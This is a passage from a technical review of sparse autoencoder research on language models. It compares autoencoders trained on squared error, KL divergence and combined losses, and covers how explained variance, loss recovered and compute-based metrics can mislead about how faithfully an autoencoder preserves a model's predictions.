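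*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) found a flaw in that comparison. Moving from an activation x towards another activation y means adding a multiple of y − x, which removes part of x as well as adding part of y, and the removal has a large effect of its own. Lee and Heimersheim therefore used the difference between two other activations, y₁ − y₂, which does not involve x. Real and artificial activations then gave almost the same results. Heimersheim later added a note to the earlier post expressing less confidence in its finding.

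Lee and Heimersheim then repeated Gurnee's experiment with the new baselines. They confirmed that SAE reconstructions cause much more KL than evenly spread random errors of the same length, but found that the reconstructions generally cause about as much KL as differences between activations. At layer 6, SAEs with a range of L0 values had nearly the same KL as the covariance-matched baseline. The agreement varied considerably between layers, and they did not explain why.

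Gurnee's measurement therefore holds up, but the description of the errors as pathological is mostly wrong. An SAE error harms the model's output about as much as an ordinary difference of the same length between two activations. This is roughly what one would expect from a training objective that ignores the error's direction.

Some errors do less damage than ordinary variation of the same length. Lee and Heimersheim also moved activations along the error directions of end-to-end SAEs, and the KL stayed low until the move reached a length of about 50. The average distance between two activations at that layer is about 82. Quite large errors can thus be nearly harmless in some directions, so an output objective has room to improve on MSE training even though the errors of MSE-trained SAEs are not unusually bad.

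An SAE can have a high KL even if its dictionary is right. If it found exactly the directions the later layers use but got the latent values slightly wrong, all of its error would lie along those directions, so it would do more harm than evenly spread noise. This can't fully explain the results for GPT-2 small, because SAE errors would then be consistently worse than random ones, and Gurnee found many that were not.

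### Which part of the error does the damage

An SAE's errors are also partly predictable from the activation it reconstructs. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) fitted a linear map from the activation to the SAE's error vector, using released SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. On held-out activations, the map explained 15% to 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE. Engels et al. call the part that the map predicts "linear error" and the rest "nonlinear error".

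Linear error probably includes features that the dictionary lacks. If an SAE has no latent for a feature, its reconstruction omits that feature's contribution whenever the feature is present, and a linear map can roughly predict the omitted part from the activation. Two findings fit this explanation. Wider SAEs with the same L0 had less linear error, while nonlinear error stayed about constant at the middle layers. Engels and colleagues also trained new SAEs separately on the linear and nonlinear parts of one SAE's error. The SAE for the linear part left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the nonlinear part, and its latents were somewhat easier to interpret.

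Engels and colleagues tested how linear and nonlinear error each affect the predictions of Gemma 2 9B, using SAEs at layer 20. They added each kind of error back to the reconstruction in turn and measured how much of the cross-entropy increase disappeared. Each contributed to the increase roughly in proportion to its size, though linear error possibly contributed slightly more than its size would predict, and neither was the main cause. If nonlinear error does stay constant as dictionaries grow, widening them at the same L0 will not remove the part of the increase it causes.

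These results suggest that size is a fair guide to how much each part of an SAE's error harms the model's predictions. Size is also a good guide when comparing SAEs built the same way. Gao and colleagues varied the dictionary size at a fixed L0 and found that both the KL divergence and the increase in cross-entropy followed a power law in the squared error. Size is less reliable for comparing SAEs built differently. At 128 active latents, Gao and colleagues' TopK SAEs on GPT-2 small raised cross-entropy less than SAEs with other activation functions did at the same squared error.

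### Why explained variance can be high when predictions are poor

When the total variance of the activations is very large, a substantial error can have little effect on explained variance. Many language models have very large total variance because of massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few entries of the residual stream at a few tokens, often including the first. These values depend little on the text, and much of the attention from later tokens goes to the tokens where they occur.

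Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the consequences in ten models. At the middle layer, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance lay along the first principal component, the single direction in which activations vary most. If this direction's share of the variance is w, the unexplained fraction U of the total splits into two terms:

U = w · U₁ + (1 − w) · U_rest

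Here U₁ is the unexplained fraction of variance along the first component, and U_rest is the unexplained fraction in all other directions. In Qwen-2.5-7B, w is about 0.9989 and the SAE reconstructs the first component almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero. U_rest is 0.33, but its weight is only 0.0011, so U is about 0.0004. The SAE therefore explains 99.96% of the total variance even though it misses a third of the variance outside the first component.

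Delisle and Tan also measured how much their SAEs, all with 64 active latents per token, raised cross-entropy. The results for five of the models were as follows.

| Model | Variance along first component | Explained variance | Unexplained outside first component | Cross-entropy increase (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.6% | 14.1% | 0.081 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 98.7% | 28.4% | 0.238 |
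| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.2% | 25.5% | 0.089 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 33.0% | 0.115 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.3% | 21.7% | 0.080 |

Of the five SAEs, the one for Gemma-2-9B has the lowest explained variance but also the smallest cross-entropy increase, while the one for Qwen-2.5-7B has the highest explained variance and the second-largest increase. Comparisons between models are rough, because the models differ in how well they predict the text without an SAE and in how sensitive they are to errors. Even so, explained variance is a poor guide to the cross-entropy increase here.

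Massive activations inflate the variance against which the score measures squared error, but they do not dominate the error itself in a trained SAE. Error along the first component made up less than 0.3% of the total.

Massive activations use up the SAE's capacity. On tokens with these activations in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs used about 63 of their 64 active latents for directions partly aligned with the first component. Delisle and Tan therefore removed this component before training and added it back, exactly, to the reconstruction. The new SAEs were still trained on squared error, but the cross-entropy increase fell by 44% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by between 0.6% and 11% in eight other models. Some of the damage that MSE-trained SAEs do can therefore be fixed without changing the activation objective, but outside Qwen-2.5-7B most of it remained.

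Many released SAEs avoid the inflated score because their developers normalise activations or leave out extreme tokens. Delisle and Tan found that the unexplained fraction outside the first component was typically 2% to 5% larger than the overall fraction for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs. It was about twice as large for Gemma Scope 2. It was about 99 times as large for Qwen Scope on unfiltered text, but the difference almost vanished when they removed the roughly 0.8% of activations with extreme lengths.

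The same effect can make SAEs appear to improve as language models grow. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, a research log from February 2026, compared SAEs with eight active latents at the middle layers of two Pythia models. The 70-million-parameter model's SAE explained 81% of the variance and raised cross-entropy by 66%, while the 410-million-parameter model's SAE explained 96% and raised cross-entropy by 76%. The larger model's activations had about 18 times the total variance, so its SAE explained more of the variance even though its error was larger relative to the activation's length. The log is weak evidence that larger models are harder for SAEs, because each SAE trained on only 10 million tokens. With 100 million tokens and 32 active latents, the larger model's SAE preserved predictions slightly better than the smaller model's.

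### Loss recovered and lost compute

Loss recovered avoids this problem because it depends only on the model's predictions, but its zero baseline inflates scores in another way. Setting the residual stream to zero at some layer erases everything the earlier layers computed, so almost any reconstruction does far better than this baseline.

Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* gives a typical case. Inserting an SAE with about 60 active latents into GPT-2 XL raised the cross-entropy from 2.88 to 3.06 nats, which corresponds to a loss recovered of about 97.5%. These figures imply a cross-entropy of about 10 nats when the activation is set to zero. Guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give 10.8, so the baseline model has lost nearly all its ability to predict text. On this scale, an SAE could score 90% while raising the cross-entropy by 0.72 nats,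 which would roughly halve the geometric mean probability that the model gives to the correct token.

Gao and colleagues proposed a more demanding scale, based on pretraining compute. Cross-entropy falls predictably as developers use more compute for pretraining, the main phase in which a language model learns to predict text. One can therefore estimate how much pretraining compute an ordinary model would need to match the cross-entropy of a model with an SAE inserted. Although their 16-million-latent SAE had a loss recovered of 98.2%, GPT-4 with this SAE inserted predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

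The two figures are compatible because cross-entropy falls slowly as training compute, C, increases. Suppose it is proportional to C^(−0.05) and a fully trained model reaches 2.0 nats. A model trained with a tenth of the compute would reach 2.0 × 10^0.05, or about 2.24 nats. If cross-entropy is 10 nats when the activation is set to zero, an SAE that raises cross-entropy from 2.0 to 2.24 nats recovers 97% of the loss. Late in training, small differences in cross-entropy correspond to most of the compute, but they barely change the loss recovered.

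The compute measure requires a curve of cross-entropy against compute for comparable models, which researchers outside the developer often lack, and the result depends on how well that curve fits. A model might also lose many rarely used abilities with little effect on its average cross-entropy, so a figure of 10% does not mean that the SAE captures a tenth of GPT-4's features or knowledge. The measure is best read as a warning that an SAE with a score near 100% can still remove much of what the last stages of training added.

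### Output damage and the choice of latents

These measurements can't show whether another objective would have learned different latents, because the error of a finished SAE depends on both its encoder and its dictionary. If the dictionary lacks a direction the model needs, only a new or changed latent can repair the damage to the predictions. If the dictionary has the direction but the encoder activates it too weakly or on the wrong tokens, training on the output could repair the damage and leave the dictionary almost unchanged. Researchers have tried to correct such errors by fine-tuning finished SAEs, but KL measured before any further training can't distinguish the two cases.

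SAEs with almost the same error can also have quite different latents. Delisle and Tan trained five TopK SAEs on GPT-2 from different random seeds and ranked each SAE's latents by how much zeroing each one raised the cross-entropy. Only 6.4% of the 50 highest-ranked latents had a close match in another SAE. When they added an L1 penalty to the training loss, the figure rose to 94.9%, while L0 and the reconstruction error outside the first component changed by less than 1%.

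Delisle and Tan trace the mismatch to massive activations. An SAE can reconstruct the first component with one latent that points along it, or with several that point partly along it and cancel in other directions. Squared error does not favour either solution, so training with each seed produces a different set of latents. Removing one latent from a set that relies on cancellation badly damages the model's predictions, which puts that latent near the top of the ranking. An L1 penalty favours latents that point more directly along the component, because they need smaller values to reconstruct it. A latent can therefore have a large measured effect on the output because of how a particular SAE divided up the activation, without corresponding to a unit in the model's own computation.

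Reconstruction error is also a poor guide to how latents act together. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) tested whether the effects of latents from six SAEs, all at the same location in Gemma 3 1B, could predict the model's behaviour when several latents were combined. The test covered three behaviours, including copying and subject–verb agreement, with 1,800 prompt-level measurements for each. Unexplained variance had rank correlations of only −0.11 to −0.01 with errors in the predicted sign of the effect, while a measure of how well the latents' effects combine had correlations of 0.27 to 0.43 with those errors.

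## Autoencoders trained from scratch on each objective

Testing whether the output objective leads to different latents requires training SAEs on each objective and comparing them, as Braun and colleagues did in 2024 when they introduced end-to-end SAEs. An earlier method, codebook features, had also trained sparse dictionaries end to end, but it performed adequately only when the language model's weights changed too. Braun and colleagues kept the model frozen, and their SAEs trained on KL needed less than half as many active latents as MSE-trained ones to preserve the model's predictions about equally well. But training on KL alone changed the activations of later layers a great deal, and each random seed produced different latents.

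### How the comparison worked

Braun and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 small just before layers 2, 6 and 10, counting from zero. At each point they trained separate SAEs on squared error, on KL alone, and on KL plus downstream reconstruction (the combined loss). Every SAE had a ReLU encoder and an L1 penalty, and started with 46,080 latents. Varying the strength of the penalty gave a curve of cross-entropy increase against L0 for each loss.

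The training text was 400,000 passages of 1,024 tokens each, about 410 million tokens, from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. On the 500 passages used for evaluation, the unmodified model had a cross-entropy of 3.139 nats. The researchers chose the architecture and most training settings to give MSE-trained SAEs the best trade-off between L0 and cross-entropy, then used the same settings for the other two losses. This favours the MSE baseline, so the comparison is more likely to understate the benefit of the output objective than overstate it.

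### Fewer active latents for the same predictions

At layer 6, both kinds of end-to-end SAE raised cross-entropy less than 45% as much as MSE-trained SAEs with the same L0, averaged over L0 values from 50 to 300. Braun and colleagues then chose SAEs with similar cross-entropy increases to study more closely.

| Layer | Training loss | L0 | Latents alive | Cross-entropy increase (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
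| 2 | MSE | 73.5 | 41,000 | 0.016 |
| 2 | KL | 33.4 | 22,000 | 0.020 |
| 2 | KL + downstream reconstruction | 36.2 | 18,000 | 0.015 |
| 6 | MSE | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| 6 | KL | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| 6 | KL + downstream reconstruction | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |
| 10 | MSE | 162.7 | 33,000 | 0.122 |
| 10 | KL | 62.3 | 25,000 | 0.131 |
| 10 | KL + downstream reconstruction | 70.2 | 25,000 | 0.144 |

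At layer 6, the MSE-trained SAE used 2.5 times as many active latents as the KL-trained one for the same effect on predictions. It used 1.9 times as many as the SAE trained on the combined loss, which also preserved the predictions better. The layer 10 SAEs are less closely matched. Both end-to-end SAEs there did somewhat more damage than the MSE-trained one, so the ratios of 2.6 and 2.3 overstate their advantage a little. (The paper's appendix gives cross-entropy figures for layer 6 that differ from these by 0.001.)

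The results are similar when the SAEs are matched on L0 instead. With about 18 active latents at layer 2, cross-entropy increased by 0.101 nats for MSE, 0.043 for KL and 0.039 for the combined loss. At layer 10, an MSE-trained SAE with 75 active latents raised cross-entropy by 0.202 nats, while a KL-trained one with 62 raised it by 0.131.

End-to-end training took two to three and a half times as long, so Braun and colleagues tested at layer 6 whether giving the MSE-trained baseline more compute would close the gap. They doubled the training data to 800,000 passages and, separately, widened the dictionary from 60 to 100 times the width of the residual stream. Neither change noticeably improved the baseline's trade-off between L0 and cross-entropy. A slightly undertrained or slightly narrow baseline therefore doesn't explain the gap, but these modest increases don't rule out that a far larger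 dictionary would narrow it.

The advantage does not depend on the L1 penalty either. Chen and colleagues later found that KL-trained TopK SAEs also reached a lower cross-entropy than MSE-trained ones on two larger models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. Braun and colleagues had also tested a second model, TinyStories-1M, which has about a million parameters and was trained on simple children's stories. Halfway through its eight layers, KL-trained SAEs again needed fewer active latents and fewer latents overall for the same cross-entropy increase. Braun and colleagues trained few SAEs with the combined loss on this model and did not repeat most of their other analyses.

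Average cross-entropy can hide the loss of a particular ability, so Braun and colleagues also tested subject–verb agreement with sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars have". They used 1,000 examples of each of four constructions. For each example, they measured how much higher the model's logit was for the correct verb than for the incorrect one, and they scaled this margin so that 100% is the original model's margin and 0% is the margin with the whole residual stream removed.

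No training loss was consistently best. For SAEs with similar L0 at layer 10, scores for agreement across a relative clause were 69% with MSE, 89% with KL and 84% with the combined loss. At layer 6, scores for agreement across a phrase like "near the cars" were 93% with MSE, 101% with KL and 79% with the combined loss. The researchers called these tests inconclusive and suggested such results may be too noisy to interpret without averaging over many tasks. The large advantage in average cross-entropy therefore did not carry over reliably to this grammatical skill.

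### Why KL alone can do worse than the combined loss

At layers 2 and 6, the combined loss gave a smaller cross-entropy increase than KL alone for the same number of latents alive. This is surprising because SAEs trained on KL alone have no other target apart from sparsity, so one would expect them to preserve predictions best. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post that announced the paper, *Identifying functionally important features with end-to-end sparse dictionary learning*, suggested that KL might be hard to train on directly, so that errors at intermediate layers provide useful guidance. Alternatively, the KL-trained SAEs might do better on KL itself and worse only on cross-entropy.

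One of the researchers replied that the combined loss also gave a lower KL at layer 2, which rules out the second explanation there. The intermediate errors might help training a little, but better tuning could well remove the difference, because the team had tuned the MSE baseline more than either end-to-end loss. This is also plausible in theory, since adding a term to a loss cannot lower the smallest KL that an SAE of a given size and L0 could reach. If the combined loss gives a lower KL, either training on KL alone must have stopped short of its best solution, or the L1 penalty must have been a poor substitute for limiting L0 directly.

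The comparison also depends on the number of live latents, which is sensitive to how training proceeds. Braun and colleagues noticed that runs with larger gradients ended with fewer live latents, and that raising the learning rate had the same effect while making predictions only slightly worse. In the matched SAEs at layers 2 and 6, the combined loss produced gradients five to seven times as large as those of KL alone. At layer 10, its gradients were smaller than those of KL alone, and its advantage in live latents disappeared.

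When the SAEs are compared by L0 instead, training on KL alone does slightly better at layer 6. KL-trained SAEs with L0s of 27.5 and 39.7 raised cross-entropy by 0.144 and 0.099 nats, respectively. Interpolating linearly between these results gives about 0.110 nats at an L0 of 36.8, where the combined loss gave 0.125. At layer 2, the combined loss remains slightly ahead. These differences are small compared with the gap between either end-to-end loss and MSE.

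### Activations in the later layers

Braun and colleagues then inserted each of the three matched SAEs and measured the squared difference between the original and resulting activations at every later layer. The KL-trained SAE produced much larger differences than the MSE-trained one at all of these layers, even though the two had nearly the same effect on predictions. The SAE trained with the combined loss produced almost the same differences as the MSE-trained one. The pattern held at all three insertion points.

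The researchers concluded that KL-trained SAEs send activations along a different path through the network, so the model may reach the same output by different computations. However, a large difference in later activations is not enough to show this. An error that no later layer uses stays in the residual stream and adds to the squared error at every later layer, so the squared error could be high even if those layers performed exactly the same computations.

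The reconstructions also differ in length, which affects both the error score and the computation. The table gives the average length of the reconstruction as a fraction of the original activation's length, excluding the first token of each passage.

| Layer | MSE | KL | KL + downstream reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| 6 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.15 | 0.32 |

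The L1 penalty pushes an SAE to shrink its reconstructions. Squared error rises when they shrink, but KL hardly changes, so an SAE trained on KL can lower its L1 penalty by scaling down the whole reconstruction. TopK SAEs have no L1 penalty, so this part of the result may not apply to them.

Shrinking the activation can do some harm because later layers still add outputs of roughly the usual size. At layer 10, the KL-trained SAE's reconstructions have only 15% of the original length, so anything a later layer adds is nearly seven times as large relative to what was already in the residual stream. Training can adjust the reconstruction to compensate, but the balance between earlier and later layers still differs from the original model's.

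An average error that includes the first token of a passage can make the later layers look badly disturbed when most tokens are much less affected, because the first token has massive activations. At layer 6 they have a length of around 3,000, and the KL-trained SAE shrinks them to 11% of that. The squared error on that token alone is then at least 7 million, which would add about 7,000 to an average over 1,024 positions. Two ordinary activations in the middle of this model are separated by roughly the same squared distance.

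Braun and colleagues rescaled the activations before comparing them, to separate differences in length from differences in direction. The end-to-end SAEs then explained much more of the variance, but the ordering of the three losses at layer 6 stayed broadly the same. Shrinkage therefore accounts for part of the difference in later layers, and the rest comes from reconstructions that point in different directions from the original activations.

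### Latents that change with the random seed

When Braun and colleagues trained a second SAE on KL alone with a new seed, most of its latents had no close match in the first. SAEs trained on MSE or on the combined loss learned similar latents with both seeds. The seed determined both the starting weights and the text samples. The two KL-trained SAEs reached similar L0 and cross-entropy, so the output objective alone does not determine the dictionary.

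Two latents could serve the same function in the model and still point in quite different directions, because the KL objective barely corrects the arbitrary components that random initialization leaves in directions with little effect on the output.

A commenter under the LessWrong post checked whether this was the whole explanation. If only the unused parts of the dictionary directions differed, matching latents should still activate on the same tokens. The commenter compared the sets of tokens that activated each latent using Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The overlap between seeds was again much lower for KL-trained SAEs than for the others. KL-trained SAEs with different seeds therefore seem to divide the text into different categories, as well as represent similar categories with different directions.

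The same commenter pointed out a flaw in the matching procedure, which lets several latents share one counterpart. If four latents in one dictionary cluster around a single latent in the other, there are four close matches when measured from the first dictionary but only one when measured from the second. The commenter therefore matched latents one to one on part of the dictionaries when comparing SAEs trained on different losses, and got results in the same direction as the paper's.

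Seed comparisons also depend on how long training lasts. Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* found that, for SAEs trained on activations, dictionaries from different seeds can keep growing more alike well after the reconstruction error has levelled off. The difference in seed stability between KL alone and the combined loss is still informative, because both used the same amount of training data.

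### How the dictionaries differ

Braun and colleagues also measured how tightly latents cluster within each SAE. They computed each latent's cosine similarity to the most similar other latent in the same SAE, then averaged these values. At layer 6, the average for the MSE-trained SAE was 0.166 higher than for the KL-trained SAE and 0.04 higher than for the SAE trained on the combined loss. They took this as a sign that MSE training splits latents into narrow variants more often.

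The number of live latents does not account for the difference in crowding. The MSE-trained SAE had more of them, but among SAEs trained on the same loss, those with fewer live latents tended to have higher similarities. The figure of 0.166 may exaggerate the reduction in splitting, because arbitrary components in unused directions make any two latents look less alike. For example, if such components make up half the squared length of two otherwise identical directions, their cosine similarity falls from 1 to about 0.5. Downstream reconstruction leaves less room for arbitrary components, so 0.04 is the safer estimate.

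On average, KL-trained latents had little in common with MSE-trained ones, and some were very dissimilar to every MSE-trained latent. Latents from the combined loss were much closer to the MSE-trained ones, but the distribution of their similarities had two peaks, one from latents with close counterparts in the MSE-trained SAE and the other from latents that pointed in very different directions. The researchers concluded that an MSE-trained SAE might be a good starting point for end-to-end training, an idea related to the fine-tuning that Karvonen later tested.

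To see what kinds of latents differed, Braun and colleagues plotted the directions from the MSE-trained SAE and the combined-loss SAE with UMAP, a method that places similar vectors near each other on a two-dimensional map. They then examined regions where one SAE had many more latents than the other. At layer 6:

- One region contained latents for the marker between documents and for some line breaks. The combined loss had 48 latents there and MSE had 2.
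- Another contained latents that were mostly sensitive to late positions in a passage. The combined loss had 18 and MSE had 91.
- In a region for the words "by" and "from", the combined loss had 20 latents, each active in a broad range of contexts. MSE had 31, including separate latents for phrases such as "led by", "killed by" and "Posted by".
- A region with 3 latents from the combined loss and 67 from MSE contained latents that make words such as "However" and "Finally" more likely at the start of a sentence.

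The latents for "by" look like the needless splitting that an output objective should discourage. The sentence-opener latents are harder to interpret this way, because the MSE-trained ones raise the probability of particular words and so clearly affect predictions. Some respond to the end of a sentence in a recipe, where "Then" is a likely next word, and others to technical text, where "Additionally" is more likely. A neighbouring region with similar latents had 19 from the combined loss and 8 from MSE. The researchers chose these regions by eye, so the counts illustrate differences between the dictionaries but do not measure how common those differences are.

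### A direction the model barely uses

The clearest difference is in layer 10, where one region of the map held 593 latents from the MSE-trained SAE and only 2 from the SAE trained on the combined loss. Though some of the 593 were interpretable individually, they had no common theme, but they all pointed away from the first principal component of the activations.

This component is almost the same as the direction of the massive activations at the first token of a passage. Markers between documents also have fairly large values along it. The SAE trained on the combined loss reproduced the component almost perfectly at the first token, with a correlation of 0.996 between original and reconstructed values. At other tokens the correlation was 0.262, much lower than for the MSE-trained SAE.

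Braun and colleagues then tested whether the model's output depends on this information at the other tokens. They replaced each token's value along the component with the value from a random token in another text, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. The KL divergence from the original output was only 0.01 nats, lower than in the same test on any of the other 29 leading components. Training with the combined loss had therefore discarded the exact values along a high-variance direction that barely affected the output. MSE training had kept those values and devoted many latents to directions partly opposed to that one.

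This is a real case of the conflict in the earlier two-direction example. It also shows why counting latents matters, because keeping the component took a cluster of several hundred latents whose shared geometry had little to do with what the model computes on most tokens.

### Wasted capacity or unused routes

Two things could explain why end-to-end SAEs have fewer active latents. MSE training may waste capacity on variation that the model does not use, as at layer 10. Alternatively, KL training may find reconstructions that produce the right output through computations the model does not normally use. Such an SAE would predict the output with few active latents but would misrepresent how the model works.

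*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), which studied a different method called activation patching, shows how an unused route can arise. In activation patching, researchers copy part of an activation from one input into the model's run on another to see what that part does. In the paper's example network, the output depends on the third of three hidden units. The first unit varies with the input but has no connection to the output, and the second is connected to the output but normally stays inactive.

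Patching along the sum of the first two units has the same effect on the output as patching the third. The patch picks up the variation in the first unit and writes part of it into the second, which passes it to the output. A researcher who saw only the output would conclude that the first two units carry the information the network uses. An SAE latent could do something similar, because its encoder can read from one direction and its decoder can write to another. Training on KL alone does not penalise a decoder for writing to a direction that affects the output but hardly varies in the original model.

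How much this matters depends on what a researcher wants to claim. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes harmless changes to activations from pernicious ones. A change is harmless to claims about the overall computation if it doesn't alter the function that the remaining layers compute. It is pernicious if it activates hidden pathways, even when the model's behaviour looks right. A change can be harmless to a claim about the model's output and still invalidate a claim about an intermediate layer. A KL-trained SAE may therefore be evidence that its latents contain enough information for the prediction without being evidence of which steps the later layers perform.

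MSE training does not guarantee natural activations either. Grant and colleagues found that reconstructions from a released SAE had a different distribution from the original activations.

There is also evidence that a training objective can create effects that the network does not produce by itself. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) examines methods that learn which part of an activation to patch. When a single direction was trained to make a chosen answer more likely, patching it often changed the output more than patching the entire activation did. In six small models on a sentiment task, the effect just before the output was 2.0 to 4.8 times as large. This is possible because the rest of the activation, if patched too, would have counteracted the change. Most of the excess disappeared when only the objective was changed, so that the direction was trained to match the effect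 of the whole activation instead of maximizing its own.

The analogy with SAEs is only partial, because KL against the original output already has a fixed target and so penalises effects that are too large as well as too small. But fixing the size of an effect does not determine its route through the model. Tanyel and Ayvaz also found that directions trained to raise the chosen answer's probability could have effects at places where patching the whole activation had no significant effect, mostly by changing attention in later layers. They note that researchers still disagree about whether dormant pathways explain the earlier patching results.

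The results of Braun and colleagues support wasted capacity as the main reason for the improvement at layer 6. The combined loss, which penalises changes to later activations, kept almost nine-tenths of the improvement from KL alone. If most of the improvement came from unused routes, the penalty should have removed it. The MSE-trained SAE raised cross-entropy by 0.228 nats with 43 active latents, compared with 0.125 for the combined loss and about 0.110 for KL alone, both with 37. The combined loss disturbed later layers about as little as MSE training did. Its latents were also stable between seeds and scored at least as well on automated tests of interpretability.

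The argument is weaker at layer 10, where the weight on downstream reconstruction was fifty times smaller and few layers remained in which a departure from the original activations could show up. Even at layer 6, a similar total squared error in later layers does not prove that the model performs the same computation, since a small error can lie in a direction to which the model is sensitive. The combined loss makes the model less likely to reach its output through routes it doesn't normally use, but doesn't rule this out.

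For autoencoders trained with KL alone, the seed results are the best evidence that preserving the model's predictions is not enough to identify its own features. Two dictionaries that have little in common but preserve the output equally well cannot both be the unique set of units the model uses. Neither necessarily relies on a dormant pathway, since they could be different ways of dividing up the same information. In the agreement test at layer 6, fewer latents were needed to preserve most of the model's preference for the correct verb with KL than with either of the other losses, which is one sign that KL-trained latents isolate useful information.

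A more direct test could adapt the checks from *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* to individual latents. Researchers could split each dictionary direction into a part that affects later layers and a part that doesn't, then measure how much the original activations vary along the first part. If they vary little along it but it has a large effect on the output, that would suggest the latent acts through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Braun and colleagues compared total errors in later layers, which can't distinguish such a pathway from harmless information left in the residual stream.

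## Whether further training brings the two results together

Two SAEs can resemble each other in three ways. They can preserve the model's predictions equally well, their latents can point in the same directions, or their latents can point in different directions that span the same subspace. Two sets of directions span the same subspace if their weighted sums produce the same vectors. For example, latents at 0 and 90 degrees in a plane span the same subspace as latents at 45 and 135 degrees, although each is 45 degrees from its nearest counterpart.

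Further training brings the predictions close together, at least for SAEs with 40 or more active latents per token. There is much less evidence that it makes the latents match, and even when two SAEs are both trained on squared error, most of their latents can differ.

### A short final phase on both errors

Karvonen tested whether an MSE-trained SAE could get the benefits of end-to-end training from a short final phase of KL+MSE fine-tuning. The loss in this phase is

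½ (‖x̂ − x‖² + α · KL), where α = ‖x̂ − x‖² / (KL + 10⁻⁸)

The rescaling factor α changes with every batch to make the KL term as large as the squared error. The ½ keeps the total at the size of the original squared error, so a researcher can keep the settings from the earlier phase, including the sparsity penalty of a ReLU SAE. A fixed weight would need tuning in each case, because the ratio between the two errors ranged from about 50 to 1,000 depending on the model, the layer and whether the activations were normalised.

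The gradient computation has to treat α as a constant, because otherwise the KL would cancel out and leave only the squared error. The gradient is then proportional to the gradient of log(squared error) + log(KL), so a 1% reduction in KL counts as much as a 1% reduction in squared error, however small either has become.

Karvonen's main comparison used TopK SAEs with about 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B, with k set to 20, 40, 80 or 160. At each k, one SAE was trained on both errors for 500 million tokens. Another was trained on squared error alone for 475 million tokens, then on both errors for the last 25 million. Both were trained on the same text in the same order. A smaller test on Pythia-160M used 16,000 latents and a k of 80.

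Karvonen calls the SAEs trained on both KL and squared error throughout "end-to-end", but the losses Braun and colleagues used leave out the squared error at the SAE's own layer. Karvonen's comparison therefore tests whether a little training on KL can replace a lot of it, not whether SAEs trained on KL alone end up similar to those trained on squared error alone.

Fine-tuning reduced the cross-entropy increase by 20% to 50%. At k = 40, 80 and 160, it matched or beat training on both errors from the start, in about half the time. On Pythia-160M it did slightly better. At k = 20 it did worse and had not finished converging. Karvonen suggests that very sparse SAEs may need more fine-tuning data or a different learning rate. One would also expect the two objectives to conflict most at k = 20, because an SAE with fewer active latents leaves out more of each activation.

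At k = 160, training on squared error alone did about as well as training end-to-end on both squared error and KL divergence throughout, or slightly better. An end-to-end run that had reached its best solution would have a combined loss at least as low as the MSE-trained SAE's, so this run had probably stopped short of it. Karvonen speculates that squared error may be easier to optimise. Fine-tuning therefore matches end-to-end training at a budget of 500 million tokens, but might not at a much larger one.

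### Adapting the model to the SAE

Chen and colleagues left the SAE unchanged and adapted the language model to work with it. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a product of two thin matrices to each frozen weight matrix and trains only the thin ones. They placed these adapters in the attention and feedforward parts of the model's layers. Training minimised the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and those of the adapted model with the SAE inserted.

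With Gemma Scope SAEs, 15 million tokens of this training removed 30% to 55% of the cross-entropy increase, leaving 0.01 to 0.17 nats. The effect varied widely across tokens, and predictions got worse on 37% of them. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, Gemma-2-2B scored 49.3% without an SAE, 44.2% with one, and 45.8% with the SAE and adapters, so the adapters recovered about a third of the lost accuracy.

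Most of the correction could take place right after the SAE. Adapters in the next layer alone gave 88% of the reduction from adapters in all later layers, and adapters further from the SAE helped less. Activations after the SAE also moved slightly closer to those of the original model, even though the loss contained only KL. In contrast, the SAEs that Braun and colleagues trained from scratch on KL alone changed later activations a great deal.

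The SAE stayed frozen, so its dictionary did not change. Predictions can therefore improve greatly without different latents. Karvonen found that fine-tuning the SAE instead, which leaves the model unchanged, worked slightly better than adapting every layer of the model and much better than adapting only the layers after the SAE.

Chen and colleagues also compared their method with much longer end-to-end training. They trained TopK SAEs on KL alone, with a k of 64, for 2 billion tokens on Gemma-2-2B and 4 billion on Llama-3.2-1B. The lowest cross-entropies they report, with the SAE inserted, were approximately these:

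| Model | MSE-trained SAE with adapters (nats) | KL-trained SAE (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.55 | 2.57 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.70 | 2.67 |

The shortcut ended slightly ahead on one model and slightly behind on the other. The KL-trained SAEs may also not have converged. On Gemma-2-2B, their cross-entropy fell from 2.60 nats after 37 hours to 2.58 after 148 hours and 2.57 after 243 hours. The researchers had also not tuned the learning rate, so it is unclear whether end-to-end training would eventually do better by a useful margin.

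### How small the correction is

Karvonen found that a very restricted change to the SAE captured more than half of the benefit of full fine-tuning. The change was a LoRA adapter of rank 2 on the SAE's own weights. A rank-2 adapter can move every decoder direction, but only by adding multiples of the same two vectors:

dᵢ → dᵢ + sᵢa₁ + tᵢa₂

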